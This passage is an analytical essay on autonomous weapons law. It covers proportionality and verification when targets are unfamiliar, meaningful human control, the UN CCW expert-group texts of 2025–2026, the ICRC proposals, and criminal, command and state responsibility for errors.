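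Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An effect model can supply predictions for both sides of that comparison. In an invented example, an attack is expected to kill one civilian and has, on average, a 72 percent chance of achieving its purpose, or 1.4 expected civilian deaths per success. Against a resistant kind of target, on which the attack works only 30 percent of the time, the figure is 3.3. The law sets no ratio, but a commander who would accept 1.4 might refuse 3.3, and the population average does not show which figure applies.

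Attackers must also take precautions by doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choosing means that minimise civilian harm, and cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the rules. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object the attack will hit. Averages such as a sensor's error rate help an officer decide how much weight to give its reports, but they do not help establish which object the attack will hit. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object selected, so approving a class of targets before launch does not fulfil it.

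### Whether a group average is enough

A commander who expects an attack to stop a vehicle is also relying on tests and engagements that involved other vehicles. In a 2013 article, the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that autonomous weapons could comply with proportionality in a similar way. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm by standard procedures, and people could set in advance how much harm a weapon may risk for each kind of target.

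The wording of the law gives this argument some support, because "expected" and "anticipated" both refer to predictions. Singapore's delegate told the UN expert group in September 2026 that the legal standard is prospective and does not require perfect prediction, according to a transcript of the talks (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Similarly, in *Galić*, a 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive casualties. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how forces may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

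The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law implicitly requires a human to judge each use of lethal force. The ICRC's delegate took a narrower position at the September talks, saying that humans must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack but need not directly control the weapon itself. A weapon that is correct on average over many attacks does not meet that requirement if its user has no idea what will happen in the current one.

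The two sides differ mainly over what a commander can do that a model can't. A commander who starts from experience can look at the case, notice something odd and abandon the estimate. A weapon without a link to an operator acts on its estimate even when its sensors miss something relevant. But commanders have this advantage only if they look at the case, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name also has little more to go on than the average of past cases.

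The duty to do everything feasible suggests a way to judge when relying on an average is acceptable. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile can't learn anything more about it, so an average may be the best information available. Using sector averages for buildings in Gaza is harder to justify if a drone could have watched the building first. A commander who sends out an aircraft with no radio link falls in between. Nobody can inspect the target, but only because the commander chose that weapon. If a drone on a fibre-optic cable could have done the same job, better information was feasible.

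Lawyers also disagree about whether a class of targets can count as the "specific military objective" at which an attack must be directed, according to SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm research institute. If it can, a commander who sends a weapon after "armoured vehicles" complies with the rule even when a type the weapon was never tested on enters the area. On a stricter reading, someone must have singled out the particular vehicle.

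### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the provision on weapons reviews. The British government had said that weapons would always remain under human control, and the group asked what kind of control this meant, and over what. It called for meaningful control over individual attacks. It later explained that a person who presses a button because a computer signals them to, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. Many states adopted the phrase, partly because it let them disagree about what it required.

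In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, defined "meaningful human control" more precisely. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. For systems that include machines, they proposed two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

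Suppose a commander authorises attacks on armoured vehicles because they are about to join an assault. If the weapon recognises a new type of armoured vehicle, its behaviour still tracks the commander's reason, although it has no data on that type. If it attacks a harvester, the commander's reason does not apply. Even a weapon that hits a tank does not track the reason if it would equally have hit a harvester in the same field, because tracking also depends on what the weapon would have done if the facts had been different.

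The same test applies to the choice of method for stopping a drone. An operator wants to use whichever method is most likely to work. If an old airframe carries a new radio that makes another method more likely to work than jamming, and the system still picks jamming, it has failed to respond to a fact that matters to the operator.

Tracing depends on what people know. A commander who knows that the model returns an average for any target type it has no data on, and who accepts that risk for a particular mission, may satisfy the tracing condition. A commander who has only heard that the system is 90 percent accurate probably doesn't. Nobody can know how a vehicle that doesn't exist yet will respond, but people can know in advance that the system's output will be a guess, and roughly how wrong it could be.

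On this account, control does not require a person to approve each attack. A gun that defends a ship against missiles can be under meaningful control if it is well understood. A person who approves a recommendation every few seconds may have no meaningful control. Real systems respond to some relevant facts and miss others, and the account includes no numerical limit on how much a system may miss, so a lawyer or tester would still need to set one.

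### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted in Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025), but no authority to negotiate a treaty. The resulting text is not binding. In 2025 its main formula became "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which does not include the word "meaningful".

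In 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states what the new formula implied. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked whether people could sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. Allowing this would matter for unfamiliar targets, because a person who exercises control only beforehand does so without knowing what the weapon will meet.

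In September 2026 the chair reversed the order to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate supported the change, arguing that some readers would take the old phrase to require continuous control while the system operates, whereas people can also exercise judgement through design, planning and activation. The British delegate added that human control was only one part of the controls that compliance may need. Bangladesh's delegate wanted more than a general legal assessment, and asked that people determine from the circumstances and anticipated effects of the attack that the use would be lawful.

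The group adopted its final report late on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as significantly watered down, mainly at the insistence of states including Russia and the United States. The chair's account of the final text and other delegations' statements point to these changes from the December draft.

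| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law that the weapons must comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Only the law that applies in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Users should show "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
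| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages too | No reference |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions | Paragraph deleted |

The December draft did not contain the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which bear directly on unfamiliar targets. By July the draft required all four, as ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes with approval, but they had been removed by the night of the adoption. The remaining requirement, as the chair described it to the United Nations, is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances.

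The loss may matter less than it seems for a system's performance on known target types, since a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unreliable weapon. But states could have used traceability and explainability to demand that a system record which earlier targets it based an estimate on, which would show when none were of the type in question.

### How the clauses apply to an unfamiliar target

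#### Effects that nobody can anticipate or limit

The December draft prohibits using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances of use. The prohibition appears to have stayed in the text. On the last day, Türkiye's delegate listed the paragraph that contained it in July among those with the word "must", according to the United Nations transcript.

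How much the prohibition restrains a force depends on what counts as anticipating a result. Suppose a force correctly expects to stop 72 of 100 drones, but its estimated probability of stopping each drone is wrong. If the prohibition concerns the overall result, the force complies. If the prohibition concerns each attack, as the ICRC's view of control implies, the force violates it, unless it could not reasonably have expected to have better information. Canada proposed the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which would help a commander who had relied on good tests of familiar types.

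The reference to circumstances is useful because it allows the same weapon, with its model unchanged, to be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. A commander might reasonably anticipate the weapon's effects in an area full of vehicles that testers have examined. That would be much harder to justify a month later, after the opponent has moved in new equipment.

#### Limits on targets, time, area and number

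Under the December draft, states should limit the types of target that a weapon can engage by itself, as well as the duration, geographical scope and number of those engagements.

A narrow list of target types excludes many vehicles that the model has no data on, provided the model can tell them apart from the listed types. A small area helps when people know what is in it. A short mission leaves less time for something new to arrive. If a new type of vehicle enters an area at random about once a week, the chance that at least one arrives is about 1 percent during a two-hour mission and about 99 percent during a 30-day patrol.

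The limit on engagements matters once a new type of object has arrived. If a model misjudges that type, it will probably misjudge every example, so a weapon that may attack three times can make the mistake at most three times before a person has to look at the results. But the limit applies to each weapon, so 50 of them could still make the mistake 150 times. The chair's proposals in the last week left out the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to restore it, and the ICRC described it as concrete guidance about scale.

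None of these limits is numerical. The ICRC told the group that there was no maximum area or time, and that states must therefore apply all the measures, even if the details vary. Canada replied that it does not regard the measures as existing obligations or as cumulative. Under Canada's reading, a state could let a weapon attack a broad class of targets for a long time if it judged that the context permitted this.

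#### Systems that change their own parameters

Under the December draft, states should also ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. In the revised draft of 3 September, the chair replaced such words with "material", which he considered less ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the clause to still allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised.

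A weapon that begins with tanks and learns in the field to attack trucks would clearly fall under this clause. It is less clear whether the clause covers a system that keeps the same class of target but updates its effect model. In the earlier example, the system switches to another method after one failed attempt at jamming, so its mission is the same but it acts differently because of what it learned. If states count that as a material change, the clause would also prevent a useful correction unless a person approved it.

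A frozen model's parameters stay the same when it encounters something new. The commander's instruction is still "armoured vehicles", but the opponent has changed what that instruction covers. A clause about modification therefore gives no protection in this case, however strictly states apply it.

The December draft calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time or that can deactivate or destroy themselves, which helps when a mission runs too long or a link fails. It also calls for measures against automation bias. But it does not require a weapon to decline targets unlike those in its training data, so a state could satisfy these clauses with a system that never does.

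### The Red Cross proposals

In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to add two rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The December draft had included a restriction to "military objects", which the July draft dropped.

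The ICRC defends the first rule by saying it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. For the second rule, it gives the example of a bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service. A weapon that has learned to treat the bus as a target may strike it after it returns to civilian use. This risk is lower with a tank, which rarely becomes a civilian object.

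These rules would have forbidden some of the most troubling publicly reported uses. The first would forbid the reported test near Bakhmut. The second would forbid sending a drone after propane tanks, as investigators believe happened in Zaporizhzhia, because the tanks are not military by nature. It would also keep autonomous weapons away from houses, where the number of people inside is often the most important unknown. Ship-defence guns could still fire at missiles.

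Recognition errors would remain. The rule permits an attack on a tank, and a weapon that mistakes a harvester for a tank will attack the harvester. An armoured ambulance could look like a troop carrier. People near a lawful target would still be at risk, because the first rule covers what triggers the weapon, not who is nearby.

Targets within the permitted class would also still differ. Limiting a system to drones would not reduce the error in the jamming example, which comes from differences between drones. Similarly, a new type of tank is a military objective by nature from the day it first appears, before anyone has outcome data for it.

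The rules would also have a military disadvantage, since combatants are lawful targets and a base may need to stop an infantry assault faster than its staff can choose each target. An alternative is to regulate how people use the weapon. The U.S. government's *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) asked whether concerns about autonomy are about the type of weapon or the way people use it, and gave the example of a missile that can recognise and attack tanks. For unfamiliar targets, both matter. A commander can fire such a missile at a column that scouts have already identified, or into a valley that might contain anything. The missile's model has not been trained on new types of vehicle in either case, but in the first, scouts have seen what is there.

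The ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly called that month for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher who studies automated war, told the Los Angeles Times (*U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots*, 2026) that supporters of a ban had "basically lost that race" because the weapons had already proved useful in battle.

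### What states have agreed to and what they want

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Decisions there require consensus, so a single state can block one. Alabama Public Radio reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to limit or prevent killing by machines without human control. The conference did not agree to negotiations. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

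The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, A News reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 voting members. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty in November. The ICRC cites 163 states in favour of a General Assembly committee resolution that called for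 negotiations on "an instrument", a word that can also cover non-binding texts.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The US and Russia argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm in war, that human control is important, and that each state should choose its own form of it. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, in The Straits Times, reported that the US sought flexibility in the September text on the exercise of human judgement. Before the November conference, the US proposed a five-year timetable for non-binding guidelines.

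The argument from existing law is reasonable on the basic duties, since nobody disputes that distinction and proportionality apply to these weapons. But existing law leaves open whether a class of targets can be a specific objective, how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status, and when average performance is good enough. If states make no common rules, each government's lawyers will answer those questions for their own weapons. Austria's delegate warned the preparatory meeting that a myriad of national interpretations could undermine the law.

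National policies differ. The American standard in Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment". France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits what it calls partially autonomous ones under a commander's "appropriate control". In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, a French admiral said this control varies with the system and the situation. British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets. Dropping it would fit their delegate's position in Geneva that control may rest partly on governance, testing and design. Those forms of control come before the weapon meets its target, so they can limit the damage when a target is unfamiliar but can't provide a judgement about that target.

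Whatever the expert group produces by 2028 will probably not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told the news agency AFP, in an article Gulf News published, that the talks' "very narrow" scope leaves out much of the AI on the battlefield, including target generation. A learned model in target-proposing software can also treat an unfamiliar person or building as an average one. Only the general rules on attack, as each armed force interprets them, apply to the officer who approves the target.

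## Who answers for an error on an unfamiliar target

Under any rules of attack, a person has to answer for an error, because software can't. In a hypothetical case, an army sends an uncrewed aircraft without a radio link to attack armoured vehicles along a stretch of road for two hours. It may not strike if it expects more than one civilian death. The aircraft finds an armoured vehicle parked beside a house that its data list as home to six people. The opponent introduced this type of vehicle a week earlier, so the effect model has no outcomes for it and uses the average for armoured vehicles. In 4 percent of past strikes, fire spread to the nearest building. That gives 0.04 × 6 = 0.24 expected deaths, which is below the limit, so the aircraft attacks.

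The new type carries far more fuel, and its true rate is 60 percent. The same calculation with that rate would have given 3.6 expected deaths and ruled out the strike. The fire reaches the house, and all six people die. The only error was in the predicted harm, since the recognition model made no mistake and the vehicle was a lawful target.

### What each person knew

The operator loaded the mission and launched the aircraft, and could do nothing after launch. Unless the operator's training covered how the effect model treats a new type of target, the operator had no reason to doubt the model.

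A supervisor with a live link would be in a harder position. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a similar case studied by the lawyer Marta Bo, in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks targets a bus full of civilians and the people in charge fail to stop it. Their liability depends on which law applies. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that failing to act usually counts as committing a crime only if the law defines the crime by its result. Additional Protocol I defines the war crime of unlawful attack this way, since it requires death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), instead punishes the act of launching the attack.

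The commander chose the class of target, the road and the two-hour period. If a bulletin about the new vehicle had reached headquarters, the commander should have asked whether anyone had tested the weapon on it. Even without a bulletin, the commander could have known that opponents introduce new equipment and that houses stood along the road.

The reviewers who approved the weapon knew which target types the testers had used. They could have asked for a test of the effect model's predictions on a target type left out of its data, though neither Protocol I nor the American directive requires one. Protocol I also sets no penalty for an official who reviews a weapon badly.

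The developer designed the model to return an average but could not have known about the vehicle, though it could still have given a general warning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls the rapid decline of AI performance outside the training data a well-documented problem. A developer who left it out of the manual would find it hard to claim that the error was a surprise. If the manual explained the problem clearly, much of the responsibility has passed to the army.

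The intelligence staff may have known about the vehicle, the developer about the average, and the reviewers about the untested types, while no single person knew enough to see the danger. Only the state, through all of them, had all of this information.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), his rule for ordinary machines is that the operator answers for a car that works as specified, and the manufacturer may answer for one that doesn't. The rule fails for a machine that learns, because neither can foresee what it will do. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

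Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He considered blaming the programmer, who may have warned the buyer about the machine's limits, the commanding officer, who cannot predict its choices, or the machine, which nobody can meaningfully punish. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for an officer to control them fully but are not fully responsible either. Sparrow argued that using a weapon is unethical if no human can justly answer for the deaths it causes. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) cites this as a leading argument against autonomous weapons.

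The invented case only partly fits Matthias's argument. The model was frozen, so the developer could have worked out before the war that it would return 4 percent for every new armoured vehicle. Only the vehicle was unforeseeable, and armies have always had to deal with new enemy equipment. The argument is stronger for a system that keeps learning in the field, since nobody can work out its predictions in advance.

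Some writers think the gap can never be closed, while others deny that it is a serious problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls the first group fatalists and the second deflationists. One deflationist reply is that responsibility attaches to the decision to deploy. A person can be to blame for taking a risk without predicting the exact harm, as a drunk driver is. Another is that commanders already answer for weapons whose effects are uncertain. Nobody can say where each shell of an artillery barrage will land, yet an officer who orders one next to a hospital cannot use the scatter as an excuse. Both replies hold only if the person knew roughly how large the uncertainty was. Artillery officers have tables for that, but the commander in the invented case had a figure that came from other vehicles.

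The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that an accountability gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger, because the law already usually treats a soldier's honest mistake that kills civilians as an accident and punishes nobody. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can measure the gaps for soldiers and for autonomous weapons separately, because people and software now produce many targeting errors together. Without an agreed failure rate, investigators also have no standard for judging a weapon too inaccurate to use.

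### What criminal law requires

A war crime normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. Legal systems distinguish several such states, and the analysis of the hypothetical case depends on which one is required.

| State of mind | What the prosecutor has to prove | The commander in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The commander wanted civilians to die | No |
| Knowledge | The commander was aware that civilian deaths would follow in the ordinary course of events | No, and perhaps not even if the commander had known the true rate |
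| Recklessness | The commander knew of a serious, unjustified risk and took it | Possibly, depending on what the commander had heard about the model and the vehicle |
| Negligence | The commander should have known of the risk | Possibly, but this is rarely enough for a war crime |

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the ICC confirmed a strict reading of this requirement in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Under that reading, neither recklessness nor foreseeing and accepting a harmful outcome (*dolus eventualis*) is enough. The judges required virtual certainty that the consequence would follow. A commander who knew that fire would spread in 60 percent of cases would not have the required certainty.

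If an army carries out 100 such strikes, each with a 4 percent chance of a fatal fire, the chance of at least one fatal fire is 98 percent. The army's leaders can be virtually certain that civilians will die, even though no officer is certain that any particular attack will kill them. The law judges each attack separately, so the leaders' certainty about the campaign does not make any single strike a crime.

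In the *Galić* judgment on Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could satisfy the requirement that an attack on civilians be wilful. National law can require even less fault. For example, American military law treats a killing by culpable negligence as manslaughter.

A model's unpredictability can make some charges harder to prove and others easier. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, explains that the harder a learning system's effects are to anticipate, the harder it is to prove that the user was aware of what would happen. She worries that this could hinder the prosecution even of people who set out to commit a crime. On a recklessness charge, though, unpredictability can help the prosecutor. If the developer had told the commander that the model has no data on new target types and returns an average, and the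 commander still sent the aircraft along a road lined with houses, the commander knowingly took a risk.

A statistically sound average can help the defence. The commander can argue that the 4 percent figure came from 900 strikes, that testers had checked it, and that a reasonable officer would rely on it. This is a good argument unless the commander had read the bulletin and so knew the vehicle was new.

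An officer who never asks how the model treats new types of target is safer from a recklessness charge than one who does, which rewards ignorance. Bo has also found that prosecutors would usually fail to prove even the lower states of mind where people work together with autonomous systems. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, her reason is that autonomy changes the conditions under which people perceive risk.

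### Command responsibility

Under command responsibility, superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard seems useful here because it covers an officer who failed to learn of the crimes.

Command responsibility requires a subordinate who committed a crime. The aircraft cannot form a guilty intention, and Rethinking SLIC, a law-of-war journal, notes that this alone might block a superior's liability. The operator is a subordinate but did nothing criminal by launching an approved weapon on an approved mission. Any charge against the commander who ordered the launch would therefore have to rest on the commander's own conduct, which again raises the question of intent and knowledge.

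A commander's liability also depends on notice of the risk. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which concentrates on cyber operations, points out that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before it causes harm. This lack of warning protects a commander much more on the first strike than on the second. Once reports of the burnt house reach headquarters, an officer who sends the same weapon against the same type of vehicle beside other houses knows about the risk. An operator who has read the reports also knows, and if the operator's conduct is criminal, command responsibility can apply to the officer as well.

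### State responsibility

States answer for the conduct of their armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* explains that when a military command uses an autonomous system, who or what carried out the act doesn't matter legally, because the conduct of a state organ is the state's conduct. The UN expert group accepted the same principle in a 2022 report, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

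A state can breach the law even when no individual is at fault. The state would argue that the attack was lawful because its forces expected 0.24 deaths, which was not excessive for an armoured vehicle. If a court agrees, the state owes the families nothing, even though its software was wrong by a factor of 15. The families' best reply is that the law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to check. If the intelligence staff had known about the vehicle for a week, the state had the information and failed to get it to the weapon. That argument works even if every officer acted reasonably on what they personally knew.

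Enforcement is slow when it happens at all. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo 325 million dollars over a war that had ended in 2003, in a case Congo had brought in 1999. Victims' families can seldom sue a state directly, because states are generally immune in foreign courts and many limit combat claims in their own. *Mind the Gap*, Stop Killer Robots' summary of a Human Rights Watch study, adds that even a successful claim might not deter future harm or give victims a sense of justice.

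### Control exercised beforehand

Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, defends the view that a commander who controls a weapon by setting its limits before launch can answer for it afterwards. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the room's temperature without watching it. Likewise, weapons that nobody can reach after launch can extend their user's will through limits on where and when they operate, what they carry, and which sensor readings count as a target.

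Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night when farmers are indoors. If it still hits a bulldozer, the commander took a known risk, much like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. Wood is more worried about decision-support software, because an officer who defers to its recommendations may approve every strike without controlling any of them.

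In the invented case, the order was to attack armoured vehicles and the aircraft attacked one, so Wood's argument covers the choice of target even though nobody had foreseen that type of vehicle. The argument is weaker on the effects of the fire. Armies know roughly how a grenade's fragments scatter because they have tested many grenades, but nobody had tested this vehicle. Wood says that a user must know a system well enough to reasonably foresee the outcomes, which implies that the uninformed commander lacked meaningful control. But he also says that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun and is using that control with gross negligence. By that reasoning, the commander had meaningful control, used it badly, and can be blamed.

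The argument is strongest for limits that work whatever the target is. Keeping the aircraft away from houses, or arming it with a weapon too small to start a large fire, would have saved the six people even if no one knew about the new vehicle. A list of permitted target types would have helped only if the recognition model could tell the new type from the listed ones. Wood excludes systems that learn in the field.

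Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that once a drone loses contact, only the inputs made before launch matter for liability, and these specify a category of target rather than a particular victim. He asks who intended the three deaths in the Zaporizhzhia strike. Wood could reply that the people who launched the drone are still responsible. Both can be right, because a person can be morally responsible for a risk without having the intent that a criminal statute requires. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants binding duties on states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that make them, which the UN text does not mention.

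### Records, signatures, investigations and payments

Several practical measures would make it easier to find out who should answer. Some already have a basis in law or policy.

| Measure | What exists | What people propose, or could add |
|---|---|---|
| Records | An American policy principle that AI should be traceable | A log for each strike, with a flag for doubtful data |
| Named approval | American senior review of most autonomous weapons before fielding | A named person who signs the limits for each mission |
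| Investigation | A legal duty on states to suppress violations and on commanders to report them | Weapons built so that investigators can reconstruct what happened |
| Compensation | A legal duty on states to pay for violations, and voluntary payments by some | Payment to victims without proof of fault |

An Australian officer's 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, proposes that after every strike that software recommended, units record the model, its confidence, the checks people made and a training-data flag. The flag would mark data of unknown origin, data from an ally, or a recently updated model. It would change the paperwork and trigger a review but would not stop a strike. The proposal includes no flag for the problem in the invented case, where the effect model had no outcomes for the target's type and used a group average.

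A weapon that explodes may leave no log. If the army keeps a copy of every frozen model it has used, investigators could partly make up for this by entering a description of the new vehicle and checking whether the model returns 4 percent. They would still lack the weapon's sensor data.

Aviv Bar Zohar, who presented a model called LEGIT at a drone conference in 2026, wants investigators to be able to establish the last meaningful human decision, what the weapon was permitted to do, and what it did. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* points out that a weapon designed or used in a way that prevents investigation makes it harder to trace a violation to a person. Protocol I and customary law already require states to prevent and suppress violations, as SIPRI researchers wrote on the ICRC's blog in 2023. The UN draft of December 2025 also called for internal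 mechanisms to investigate and report incidents. But a log that proves a commander received a warning is also evidence for a prosecutor, so armed forces have a motive to keep poor logs. A court or commission could counter this by assuming that a missing log, if it was required, would have supported the victims.

A signed limit for the invented mission might allow the weapon to attack five tested types of vehicle, at least 300 metres from any house, until a stated hour, and record that a particular officer has read how the model behaves on other types. That officer could not later plead ignorance. But the signature could become a formality, with the blame falling on a junior officer who had no real choice. *The Cove* article recommends that a second person of set rank approve riskier strikes. It also recommends a short script of questions for the legal officer, including whether the target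 is lawful on evidence that does not come from the AI.

Compensation without fault would help the six people's relatives even if nobody broke the law. Under a 2019 act of Congress, the Pentagon could make voluntary payments for civilian deaths and injuries from its use of force, without admitting liability. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof's proposal of "war torts", modelled on civil injury claims, would go further and require states to pay for the harm autonomous weapons do where no individual can be convicted. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, wants to go beyond money and make people accountable for killings by such weapons.

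Automatic payment would make claims involving unfamiliar targets easier to prove, because families would only have to show that the weapon caused the deaths, not what information the model had about the vehicle. The army would pay for each poor prediction, which would give it a financial reason to test the model on new types of vehicle sooner. The sums might be too small to change a rich state's behavior much, and if payment ended the case without an investigation, the next commander could be left without a warning about the error.
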